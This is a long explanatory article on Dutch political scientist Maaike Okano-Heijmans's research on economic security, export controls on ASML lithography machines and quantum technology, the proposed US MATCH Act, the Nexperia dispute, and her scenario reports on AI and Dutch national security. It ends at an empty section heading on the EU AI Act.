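# Maaike Okano-Heijmans on economic security, chip export controls and technology diplomacy

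## Her background and her idea of economic security

Maaike Okano-Heijmans is a political scientist at the Clingendael Institute, a think tank on international affairs in The Hague, where she leads the programme on the geopolitics of technology and digitalisation. She studies how governments use trade, investment and technology to gain influence over one another, and what the Netherlands and the European Union can do when others use those tools against them. Most of her recent work concerns economic security, the protection of a country's economy and technology from coercion, disruption and harmful dependence on others. Her subjects include export controls on chip-making machines, Europe's reliance on American and Chinese technology, and partnerships with governments in Asia.

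She came to these subjects through the study of Japan. According to the Clingendael Institute's profile *Maaike Heijmans*, she took a master's degree in Tokyo and worked at the Japanese embassy in The Hague before joining Clingendael in 2006. In 2012 she received a doctorate from the University of Antwerp for a thesis on economic diplomacy that focused on Japan, and she has taught a course on non-Western diplomacy at Leiden University since then. She published for most of her career as Maaike Okano-Heijmans, but the Clingendael Institute now lists her as Maaike Heijmans, even for older reports. She turned to technology later, as an older *Clingendael Spectator* profile gives her main interests as economic diplomacy and the international relations of East Asia.

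Much of her writing is commissioned research, in which a ministry pays the institute to study a question and then decides what to do with the report. Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono wrote *Strengthening digital economic security in Europe* (2023) for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy. Under the report's disclaimer, the three researchers alone are responsible for its contents, and the ministry does not endorse them. This protects the independence of the findings more than that of the question, which the ministry sets. The Dutch government had already decided to seek more digital autonomy and was preparing measures for that autumn, so the report deals at length with how to do it, which partners to work with and whose example to follow, and only briefly with whether the policy is worth having.

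### From economic diplomacy to economic security

In *Conceptualizing Economic Diplomacy*, Okano-Heijmans (2011) tried to clarify a term that academics and officials were using to mean different things. She opened with a letter to the Dutch parliament in which the foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen, credited economic diplomacy with adding 100 to 200 million euros a year to national prosperity. The study behind that figure had counted only trade missions that included a cabinet member, which are one of many instruments of economic diplomacy.

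She defines economic diplomacy as both the use of political means to make a country more prosperous and the use of economic leverage to make it politically more stable. She arranged its tools along a line from a "business end" to a "power-play end". Commercial diplomacy is at the business end, where governments and firms promote trade and investment together and weigh costs and benefits commercially. Sanctions are at the power-play end, and governments judge them by their strategic results. Trade negotiations, financial diplomacy and inducements such as aid fall in between, and their place on the line varies by country. European and American aid tends to serve political aims such as good governance, while Japan, China and India use aid to build up trade and prefer to call it economic cooperation. The tools can also conflict, since a government that imposes an embargo loses trade.

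Okano-Heijmans's book *Economic Diplomacy* (2013), which grew out of her thesis, takes Japan as its main case. She argues that commercial and political interests reinforce one another, so governments should plan for them together. She found that strategists in the United States and Europe had paid more attention to the link between economic and military power.

The 2011 article already treats economic security, meaning a nation's prosperity and political stability, as the goal of economic diplomacy. In that article governments mostly use economic tools to influence others, whereas in the later work European governments of the 2020s are often the targets of such tools. Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono traced the change to the contest between the United States and China over technology that sharpened from 2018, the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Companies also become central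 in the later work. Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp (2025), in *How Dutch companies deal with economic security*, a brief for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, describe firms that built supply chains for efficiency, with minimal stocks, and now have to diversify or move them. A firm's investors, tenders, staff and suppliers have all become possible weak points.

These publications define economic security somewhat differently. The 2025 brief uses the ministry's definition, which is the resilience of the economy and of business to risks from international economic activity and geopolitics. *Beyond LEGO* (Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard, 2025) defines it as the EU's ability to make decisions and assert itself in the digital domain. A stockpile of minerals, for example, would help with resilience but do little for the EU's ability to act in the digital domain.

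The second definition comes close to an older term, open strategic autonomy, which is the EU's aim of being able to act on its own choices while staying open to trade. The Netherlands and Spain had pressed for the word "open" when France was promoting strategic autonomy. The term had nearly disappeared by June 2023, when the European Commission launched its European Economic Security Strategy. Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono found it only once in the strategy's 14 pages. They advised the Dutch government to restate its own programme as "digital economic security" and concentrate on measures. The shift from open strategic autonomy to economic security is therefore partly a change of label to match the EU's wording.

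### Four tasks

To sort what governments were doing, the same three authors divided policy into four tasks:

- Promote means building economic and technological strength through trade, investment and innovation. Dutch public funding for quantum research, through the organisation Quantum Delta NL, is an instance.
- Shape means using diplomacy and rules to influence what happens abroad, for example by helping to write international cybersecurity standards.
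- Regulate means laying the legal foundations for safeguarding European interests. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, belongs here.
- Protect means reducing dependencies and vulnerabilities. Since June 2023 the Dutch "Vifo Act" has let the government review investments and mergers that could endanger national security.

Shape mainly supports Promote, and Regulate mainly supports Protect. The boundaries are loose (the authors list both the EU's AI Act and its Critical Raw Materials Act on both sides), so the scheme works better as a checklist than as a classification. Using it, the authors found that governments had moved quickly on Regulate and Protect but had put too little money and effort into Promote and Shape.

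The EU's 2023 strategy has three headings: promote, protect and partner. The first two match those of Okano-Heijmans, Ferreira Gomes and Kono at Clingendael. Partner covers much of what they call Shape, while Regulate has no heading of its own in the EU strategy. The Commission had in mind reliable countries with the same objectives, but the Clingendael researchers also wanted to engage India, Vietnam, Turkey and Brazil on protective measures. They accepted that Europe must first decide what it is willing to give up. For India, they suggested reconsidering old export controls (rules requiring a government licence to export certain goods or knowledge) on products that are no longer very sensitive. When the strategy came out, Okano-Heijmans and Ferreira Gomes had already called it a milestone, but one too occupied with risks, and urged the EU to reach out to companies and emerging economies.

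Bruegel's *From strategy to doctrine* (2025) points out that the EU first drew up its economic security strategy at a time of close transatlantic cooperation and mainly with Chinese manufacturing in mind, and that it now has to plan for American coercion as well. The EU presented a further Joint Communication on economic security on 3 December 2025. Calcara and Doppen (2026) expect its implementation to involve a trade-off between legal certainty for companies and fast responses to new threats.

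### Five layers of technology

The four tasks describe what kind of action is needed but not where. To show where, Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono adapted the "stack", a software engineering model of a product as layers that must all be present for it to work. They applied it to countries and kept five layers. The table combines their description of each layer with Europe's position, taken from two publications derived from *Beyond LEGO*: IE University's *Reducing Europe's Technological Dependencies Through Strategic Indispensability* and the Center for the Governance of Change's *Securing Europe's Digital Future* (2025).

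| Layer | What it contains | Where Europe stands |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Minerals and other physical inputs | China refines about 90% of rare earth elements |
| Hard infrastructure | Chips, batteries, sensors, cables, antennas, storage | Relies on Taiwan's TSMC for advanced chips; leads in some chip-making equipment |
| Soft infrastructure | Cloud services, operating systems, databases | European firms have barely 10% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, American firms nearly 70% |
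| Data | Business data, personal data, data about data | Influential privacy law, but heavy use of American companies for storage |
| Applications and services | The programs people actually use | American firms have great weight in the consumer market |

Europe imports more than 80% of the digital infrastructure and services it uses. A strong company in one layer of digital technology does not end Europe's dependence in the others. For example, a lead in chip-making equipment does not give a hospital an alternative to its American cloud provider.

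In 2023 the authors left out the original model's "Intelligence" layer because they judged it relatively insignificant for autonomy. They covered AI under applications instead, but the choice has aged poorly. By 2025 *Beyond LEGO* used an AI chatbot as its worked example and counted algorithms among the building blocks. The authors' 2023 recommendation to have back-up plans in every layer, including analogue ones, has lasted better. They worried that the Netherlands was phasing out cash and non-digital access to public services for the sake of efficiency.

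### The argument of *Beyond LEGO*

The paper, which IE University in Madrid published in April 2025, uses this picture to advise on where to spend. It starts from the premise that dependence exposes Europe to coercion, and there is good evidence for this. EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025) describes how Beijing used export controls on critical minerals to restrict supplies to the United States and most other countries.

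The next premise is that Europe cannot make everything itself. Other writers on semiconductors agree. Encompass' *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* says the chip supply chain is too long and specialised to reproduce in Europe, even with factories there, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* adds that Europe cannot win a subsidy race against the United States and China.

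If Europe has to choose where to invest, Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard would put the money where it already competes, especially where it can hold a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing chips. Controlling such a step gives Europe what they call strategic indispensability, meaning that others cannot do without Europe and so hesitate to pressure it. As the Clingendael Institute puts it in its summary of *Beyond LEGO* (2025), indispensability implies "co-dependency, reducing the risk of external coercion".

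The argument depends most on this last step, which has the least support. It resembles the economist Solomon Polachek's argument that more trade and investment make conflict less likely, which Okano-Heijmans discussed in 2011. She remarked then that such work did not settle when policies of this kind succeed. For a chokepoint to deter, the other government must need the product, be unable to replace it soon, and believe that Europe would really withhold it. China's mineral controls fit this idea poorly, because most countries were subject to them despite what they sold to China. A defender could answer that few of those countries sold anything irreplaceable, or that China would have gone further otherwise, and the episode cannot rule that out. A chokepoint can also attract pressure. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* records repeated American lobbying of the Dutch government to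 revoke ASML's export licences for China. It is safer to conclude that indispensability gives other governments more to lose from coercion, though nobody has measured how much more.

The paper's other recommendations do not depend on that step. Buying minerals from more countries and building up European cloud companies would make Europe less dependent on others, whether or not it gains leverage over them.

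### Cost, protectionism and substitutes

Selective funding is cheaper than funding everything, but it is still expensive, and governments may choose badly. Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Kono partly conceded this in 2023, writing that public funds for growing technology companies might be "a necessary short-term evil" but that the real solution was to reform visas, labour systems, banking and education. They also thought that investing in trusted suppliers from partner countries could partly replace the costlier promotion of European champions.

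Brussels Signal's *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit* (2026) also questions whether governments can create a chokepoint at all. It shares the aim of indispensability but objects that no sovereignty programme produced ASML, which grew over decades through engineering, patient capital and supplier networks. The 2023 report partly answers this objection by noting that the company that became ASML received state support in the 1980s, when it most needed help. Both claims can be true, because this history shows that public money can keep a promising firm alive but not that officials can pick the next one in advance.

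The Elcano Royal Institute's *A Spanish-Dutch view on open European strategic autonomy*, written in partnership with Clingendael, lists the lure of protectionism as the first pitfall, followed by subsidised reshoring as a quick fix and the picking of national winners. Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp acknowledge that many developing economies already see Western and Chinese economic security policies as protectionist. In response, the 2023 report recommends proportionate and precise measures, and investment programmes that involve the eventual buyers, so that a market exists for what the state helps to build. This works reasonably well for research funding, but less well for the proposal in *Beyond LEGO* that public buyers should favour European cloud providers. That proposal is a preference for domestic suppliers, even if there are security reasons for it in government and health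 care.

Rivals can also build substitutes. A Clingendael Institute analysis of the chip industry points to the progress of the Chinese companies SiCarrier, SMIC and DeepSeek, and reports an argument for easing export restrictions so that ASML can keep its position in China against state-backed competitors. It advises caution, since Europe would first have to decide how closely to align itself with Washington and Beijing. The Center for the Governance of Change's brief proposes supporting research and scale-up so that European capacities stay hard to replace. That is sensible, but it requires repeated spending, so the objection about cost applies here too.

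### Her position since 2025

The Clingendael Institute's *Exploring Economic Security Toolkits* (March 2025), which Okano-Heijmans wrote with Floor Stoelinga and Tobias Koster, compares policy instruments in eleven countries, from the United States and China to Finland and Taiwan. It sorts the measures under the EU's three headings of protect, promote and partner, instead of the four tasks of 2023. The focus has moved towards organisation. The report recommends a coherent Dutch approach and offers as models Finland's close work with business, Japan's Economic Security Council, Taiwan's Asia Silicon Valley plan and French economic intelligence.

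The November 2025 brief for the Ministry of Economic Affairs examines how far these ideas have reached companies. It draws on a survey Clingendael ran between May and July 2025, following the 2023 report's suggestion to copy Japan's regular business survey. Ninety Dutch companies in sensitive technologies and vital services started the questionnaire and 67 finished it. Only 54% knew the term economic security, against 99% in Japan. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a fifth of the Dutch respondents were firms with ten employees or fewer, and 70% of large firms knew the term. The brief's summary also describes nearly half the companies as largely unfamiliar with the concept, but this includes the 27% who answered "neutral"; 19% called themselves unfamiliar.

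After reading the ministry's definition, 87% of respondents saw risks for their own company. The definition focuses on risk, which makes that answer more likely, so it may be more informative that 67% had taken extra measures in the past five years because of geopolitical developments. Only a third knew of the government's advice desk for companies or its investment screening office. Okano-Heijmans, van der Laan and Houtkamp conclude that after years of protective rules, companies now want knowledge and support. They advise the government to present economic security as a source of both opportunities and risks.

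## Export controls on chips and quantum technology

The Dutch company ASML, the standard example of a chokepoint, makes lithography machines, which print the circuits of a chip. The machine shines light at a patterned plate, shrinks the image with lenses or mirrors and projects it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chip factories repeat this for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength allows finer lines and therefore smaller transistors.

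Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML sells DUV machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

The difference matters for AI because smaller transistors do more calculations for the same electricity. TSMC in Taiwan uses EUV machines to make Nvidia's leading AI chips. A factory without EUV can still shrink transistors, though not as far, by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion DUV machine, but this costs more and produces more faulty chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made an advanced phone processor for Huawei this way in 2023. The dispute over exports to China has therefore moved from EUV machines to DUV machines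 and their maintenance.

### Dutch controls since 2019

| Date | Dutch measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The government does not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, after American lobbying |
| January 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan reach an understanding with the United States on limiting exports of chip-making equipment |
| March 2023 | The government tells parliament that it will introduce national rules |
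| September 2023 | ASML needs a licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV machines |
| September 2024 | The licence requirement extends to two older immersion models, over which Washington had already claimed authority |
| April 2025 | The requirement extends to more equipment for measuring and inspecting chips |

The Dutch rules name no country. Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Dekker (2024) write in *Balancing openness, economic security and national security* that in practice the rules broadly matched American controls against China, and that the United States had pushed both allies to follow it. They highlight three aims that the Dutch government gave in a March 2023 letter, which were to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other undesirable uses, to prevent long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve the country's technological leadership. Governments had traditionally used export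 controls to stop the spread of weapons, but the letter openly made a lead in technology a matter of national security as well.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of the US Congress proposed to tighten these controls whether or not The Hague agreed. The original version of their bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, covered all immersion DUV machines, whatever their performance. It gave allied governments 150 days to adopt the same controls, which included refusing licences to service machines at certain Chinese factories. If an ally did not comply, American agencies would have to apply US controls to its exports. The legal basis would be American content, since the bill covers foreign products that contain any controlled US parts. ASML's machines easily meet that test because the company makes light sources in San Diego.

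The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). A substitute text for that session, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), was somewhat milder. It gave allies 240 days and replaced the policy of denial with a "presumption of denial", under which officials normally refuse a licence but may make exceptions. Both versions would expire after five years.

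Supporters then set out to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Faisal also reports that allies would again have 150 days, and that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. This may not be much of a concession, because the April substitute also required a licence, with a presumption of denial. The bill was not yet law on 5 December. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a Dutch news agency report, reported that a vote was expected in the middle of the month and that the bill had almost no chance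 of being rejected while it remained tied to the defence budget.

The Dutch government objects to both the content and the method of the US bill to curb ASML's sales. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and said that existing agreements were enough. He planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect,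 according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

The Netherlands already restricts exports of many of the machines in question, so much of the dispute is about who decides what to restrict. Objections on that point would hold even if tighter controls worked perfectly.

### Her work on the chip industry

Okano-Heijmans and Gomes wrote the chapter on Japan in a Leiden Asia Centre report on Dutch links with the chip industries of China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India. Clingendael's *Dutch semi-conductor interests in Asia* summarises the report. Its starting point was that analysts had closely studied how American restrictions affected Dutch companies but had no clear overview of Dutch interests in Asia.

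The chapter follows the Japanese industry from the 1960s through world leadership and decline to its recent recovery. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans find that the Japanese government played a significant role in every phase, and they link the decline to concessions it made to the United States. They think Europe can learn from Japan's clear objectives, which encourage companies and officials to act early and together. That lesson may have a limit, because Japan also had a purposeful industrial policy in the 1980s and still gave way to the United States, on which it relied for defence.

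She also comments on chips in the press. Clingendael lists among her media appearances a *de Volkskrant* article of 5 June 2026 headlined, in translation, "Lack of own chips causes headaches, but the EU is not powerless". The newspaper wrote the headline, so it is weak evidence of her own view, though it is compatible with her published argument that Europe should build on the steps it already controls.

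### The report on quantum technology

Okano-Heijmans sets out her reasoning about controls most directly in the April 2024 report with Gomes and Dekker. Quantum technology uses the behaviour of matter and light at the smallest scales for sensing, communication and computing. It is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break some of the encryption that protects secret communications. The three researchers wrote the report for Quantum Delta NL, a Dutch funding organisation that exists to build up a quantum industry, and take sole responsibility for the contents. The organisation has reason to fear early controls, and the report gives much more space to the danger of acting too early than to the danger of acting too late.

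The researchers interviewed experts and held two workshops in November and December 2023. They asked participants to imagine the year 2030, assuming that competition with China had continued. The four resulting scenarios differed in how closely EU countries cooperated with one another and whether the United States worked with them or acted alone. They ranged from a Netherlands facing American pressure by itself to a coordinated EU in an equal partnership with Washington. The researchers judged the equal partnership the most desirable scenario but "utopian" to many, and expected at best a lighter version of it.

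Such an exercise helps clarify preferences, but it is weak evidence about what will happen. The report does not give the number of participants. Its appendix describes a cooperative United States and a unilateral one in nearly the same words, apparently by mistake, which makes one of the two variables unclear. Because the exercise treated competition with China as fixed, it hardly covered how Beijing might retaliate.

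#### Openness and security

The report mainly concerns a trade-off between national security, economic security and openness. National security means keeping dangerous technology from adversaries. Economic security, in the report's sense, adds the aim of staying ahead of them. Openness to trade and foreign researchers helped create that lead, so a control can weaken what it protects, for instance when a laboratory loses foreign talent because of rules against leaks. Software and knowledge are also difficult to control in practice, since customs officers cannot inspect them at a border.

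International agreements offer little help. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block decisions. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues suggest that such forums also discuss controls with economic aims, but separately from controls on nuclear weapons or missiles. Governments broadly agree on the latter, and separate discussions would protect that agreement. It is unclear how a deadlocked forum could take on a more divisive subject, or which discussions would cover advanced chips, since the same chip can be used to train a commercial model or a military one.

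#### Too early or too late

The chip industry's suppliers and chokepoints are known, but the quantum industry's were still taking shape in 2024. Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors warn that premature controls on quantum technology could hold back European innovation, scare off partners and make domestic firms lose their advantage. Governments would also learn less about their rivals' progress once joint research stopped. The expectation of controls was already discouraging some Western researchers and start-ups from working with partners in rival countries.

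The opposite risk is that controls come too late. According to the report, existing rules fail because private companies now develop and sell new technology before governments have assessed its dangers, so the control lists lag behind. As a rule of thumb, it recommends more openness while scientists are working out the basic principles and more caution once practical applications follow. It also recommends treating each branch of quantum technology separately. This is sensible, but the timing of controls depends on deciding when a branch has moved from one phase to the next, and the report does not specify how officials would tell.

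#### Coalitions of technology holders

Each EU government grants its own export licences, and the authors did not expect this to change. They proposed that the countries with advanced capabilities in a technology agree on an approach among themselves and then take it to the whole EU. Articles 9 and 10 of the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation already provide a legal route, under which one country can publish a national control and others can require licences for the same goods. By 2024 the Netherlands had begun to use this route for chip-making equipment and Spain for quantum technology.

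Under the proposal, a small group can move faster than 27 governments, countries with few specialists can use the work of others, and no government has to face foreign anger alone. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and related equipment to the EU's common control list, after Spain, France and others had introduced national controls. This sequence resembles what the report recommended and gives the proposal some support, although there is no sign that the report caused it.

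### ASML and pressure from an ally

Okano-Heijmans and Dekker argued for joint EU action in *The US–China trade–tech stand-off* in August 2019, when the Dutch government was still reluctant to give the EU even a coordinating role. According to the 2024 quantum report, the government first negotiated with Washington alone, then realised that holding a chokepoint exposed it to foreign pressure and turned to the EU for protection against both Washington and Beijing.

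The same report advises Europe to "identify and own choke points" to become indispensable. If owning a choke point attracts pressure, that advice depends on whether European coordination offers protection, and the MATCH Act is a hard test of that. The Netherlands now has support from the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who has insisted that allies agree on export controls through consultation, and Jetten made his criticism beside the French president. American lawmakers have nevertheless continued to advance the bill.

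The authors foresaw part of this. They thought the United States was unlikely to stop acting unilaterally, and wrote that European countries could resist better if they depended on it less in other fields, above all defence. The setback is therefore stronger evidence that coordination is not enough than that it is not worth pursuing. They pay less attention to ASML's dependence on American parts, which gives Washington leverage over the Dutch chokepoint. The Netherlands could in theory threaten to withhold machines from American chip factories, but doing so would hurt ASML and antagonise the country that does most to guarantee Dutch security.

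### Nexperia and Chinese retaliation

Nexperia, a chip company in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple components that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions, because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, where the company packaged about 70% of its products. Carmakers in Europe and Japan soon warned of shortages.

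US pressure also played a part. Wingtech was on an American trade blacklist, and court documents show that US officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to be exempt. China relaxed its ban after Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

Clingendael's *Fragmented Europe* (2026) studies the Dutch case alongside that of ASML. Clingendael contributed the Dutch chapter and lists Anouschka Modak, an intern at the institute, as an external author. It is unclear whether Okano-Heijmans contributed to it, so its conclusions may not be hers. According to Clingendael's summary, the two cases are fundamentally different, but in both, governments use dependence as a weapon. Dutch technology gives the Netherlands leverage over China but also draws it into the contest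 between China and the United States.

The case fits the quantum report's reasoning poorly in two ways. The report looks for chokepoints mainly in advanced technology, but China's leverage came from packaging cheap, mature components. Carmakers could have switched to other suppliers eventually, but not within weeks. The harm also fell largely on countries that buy the components. A coalition of technology holders brings together the countries that make a product, so it could easily leave out those that would suffer most from retaliation. Consulting major users as well would address this, but would slow decisions somewhat.

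### The dispute over whether controls work

Supporters of the MATCH Act think Dutch and Japanese controls are too weak. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington campaign group, argues that the bill would close a gap between American and allied restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also describes a commercial motive, because American toolmakers lose business when they are barred from sales that foreign competitors can still make. The April substitute reflects this motive by forbidding any deadline extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

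There is good evidence that the gap exists. SMIC made its 2023 processor without EUV, on the kind of machine that the bill targets. The controls also tightened slowly and in stages, which gave Chinese customers time to stockpile, and in early 2024 they accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales.

ASML argues that a blockade would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese post that relays a report from the trade publication Digitimes. The company has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to try an inferior domestic machine. If it can't, Chinese toolmakers gain customers, income and experience. The MATCH Act as introduced concentrates on equipment that China cannot yet produce in volume at comparable quality. Losing access to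 this equipment would hurt China most, so Chinese substitutes for it would also be the most valuable.

The two arguments are compatible, because controls can hold China back for some years and still end its dependence on ASML sooner. The disagreement is about how long the delay would last and how much those years are worth. Past experience does not settle this, because China was subsidising its own chip industry before 2019 and its progress since then is not simply a result of the controls.

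Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Dekker accept that governments use controls to slow China, and they do not say whether the Dutch rules on DUV machines should be stricter. Their concern about losing markets and losing sight of rivals' research is close to ASML's. However, their strongest warning is about acting too early on young technologies, and lithography is a mature one with well-known suppliers. Their reasoning therefore gives the Dutch government a better case against Washington's unilateral approach than against stricter controls.

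## AI, national security and dependence on the United States and China

The Netherlands controls lithography technology that other countries need, but in AI it is mainly a customer. American companies make the chatbots that most Europeans use and run most of the data centres behind them. Okano-Heijmans has written about this dependence since 2024, usually with Alexandre Gomes, a research fellow in her programme. They wrote a brief on ChatGPT and a longer report on national security for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI). The authors alone are responsible for the contents of both.

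### Why ChatGPT came from California

Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2024), in *Decoding ChatGPT's Success*, trace OpenAI from its founding in 2015 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They attribute its success mainly to its mission, people and money. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised safe AI for everyone, which attracted researchers from Google and Facebook. Investors pledged a billion dollars at the start, and Microsoft invested another 13 billion between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI was also willing to release an imperfect product, while Google kept its models in closed tests.

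The brief studies one success and no failures, so it cannot show which of these factors mattered most. The evidence that the mission mattered is the most ambiguous. The mission helped recruit the founders, but OpenAI released ChatGPT after creating a for-profit company to raise money, and several founders left as OpenAI retreated from its original purpose.

The authors conclude from this history that Europe should join up its capital markets, consider common EU debt and concentrate on niches such as AI for health care. The case supports their advice about capital but not about niches, since OpenAI succeeded with a general product and enormous spending. The advice about niches comes from their wider argument about becoming indispensable. They also doubt that regulation explains Europe's lag. In a survey by Techleap, a Dutch organisation for start-ups, founders of AI companies ranked regulation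 sixth among their obstacles, behind funding, industry awareness, market access, talent and data.

### Three scenarios

The longer report, *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025. Okano-Heijmans and Jelle van den Wijngaard were the other two authors. The four authors interviewed experts and held a workshop in spring 2025 with people from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI sector. They looked three to five years ahead and chose two uncertainties: whether the Netherlands and the EU would have access to the most advanced AI, and how widespread AI would become. Combining these gave four possible futures, which the participants also varied by the availability of open-source models (those anyone can download and run). The authors developed the three that differed most from the present.

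In the open-source scenario, AI improves more slowly than some had hoped, but free models become the standard and everyone has them, including terrorists. In one imagined attack, a swarm of drones re-routes itself around jamming and sets fire to five container ships in the port of Rotterdam, and the police cannot tell who sent the drones. Dutch companies also use free models to extend their lead in farming and health technology.

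In the agent scenario, AI is everywhere. Agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks without a person directing each step, sort patients in Dutch emergency departments and replace many junior lawyers, designers and programmers. The Netherlands has competitive models of its own, but countries lose technical leads so quickly that no government feels safe. For instance, the United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap anti-missile weapon, and within weeks China has adapted it and passed it to Russia.

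In the dependence scenario, only the United States and China have highly advanced AI. President Trump makes the EU choose between American and Chinese technology and threatens to cut off American AI. The EU gives in and drops most of its ethical rules for AI. China, meanwhile, uses software updates to take control of Russian industry and infrastructure.

The authors rated the impact of each scenario on the six interests in the Dutch government's 2023 security strategy.

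| Scenario | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | None | Territory, physical safety, economy, ecology, social and political stability | International legal order |
| Agent | Ecology, social and political stability, international legal order | Territory, physical safety, economy | None |
| Dependence | All six interests | None | None |

Only dependence rates high on all six, but the table is weak evidence that it is the worst danger, because Gomes and colleagues give no criteria for their ratings. *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, 2024), an earlier analysis of AI by the Dutch intelligence and counterterrorism services, has an annex with criteria for judging impact on national security interests. One of the ratings by Gomes and colleagues also conflicts with their own text. They rate the open-source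 scenario low for the international legal order, yet warn that the lack of effective rules in this scenario would undermine the country's capacity to uphold that order.

The dependence scenario also includes disasters that dependence does not cause. Mass layoffs, or a national power cut after household robots drive up electricity demand, could happen just as easily with European AI. The authors also did not rate the future closest to the present, so readers cannot tell how much worse than today "medium" would be.

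The situation in December 2026 has features of all three scenarios. Agents are widely used, especially for programming. The best open models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones, whereas the dependence scenario assumes that open models are far inferior. Cyberattacks have become easier, as expected in the open-source scenario. AFM's *Geavanceerde AI-modellen vergroten cyberrisico's voor ondernemingen* (2026), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator, warns that new models help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, leaving companies less time to respond. But closed models can also add to this danger, so limiting open ones would not remove it.

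### Where the authors locate the risk

One of the report's ten starting points is that the real danger comes from how people and institutions "embed AI into society", not from the technology itself. On this view, AI mostly amplifies existing problems such as disinformation, inequality and social instability. This describes some cases well, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the report discusses. In that case, a biased risk model did serious damage because officials did not oversee it properly.

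It describes other cases less well, including some on the authors' list. They also write that the spread of powerful models inevitably weakens security, and that agents become less predictable because they plan and act independently. Those dangers come partly from what the technology can do, and careful use by Dutch institutions would not remove them.

The authors also class all recent breakthroughs as "narrow AI", meaning statistical models that predict outcomes within a narrowly specified domain. They explicitly exclude artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable and adaptable as humans at most tasks, from the report's scope. The label "narrow" is hard to defend. A year earlier, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans had distinguished general-purpose AI from narrow AI and put ChatGPT in the general-purpose group because it could write essays, plan a trip and produce code. The agents in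 the 2025 report, which take over the work of both lawyers and programmers, are not narrow either.

It is easier to understand why the report leaves out general intelligence, since a report for two government agencies has to limit its scope and experts disagree about when general intelligence might arrive. But the authors write that prediction is impossible because nobody knows how mature AI is. They chose scenarios to prepare for what could happen instead of what is most likely, which is a reason to include at least one in which AI advances much further.

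The report does not address loss of control over AI, where a system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it. Neither do the brief on ChatGPT and Okano-Heijmans's 2024 paper on cloud services. The brief comes closest when it mentions the 2023 open letter about AI's risks to humanity, which had more than a thousand signatories, but it does not discuss the letter's argument. In the dependence scenario, Russian robots stop obeying Russian commands because they are waiting for instructions from Beijing, so control passes to another government and the machines still do what their makers want. Some of the report's recommendations, such as independent checks on software updates and human oversight of important decisions, might also help against loss of control, though the report does not propose them for that purpose.

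### The EU's AI Act

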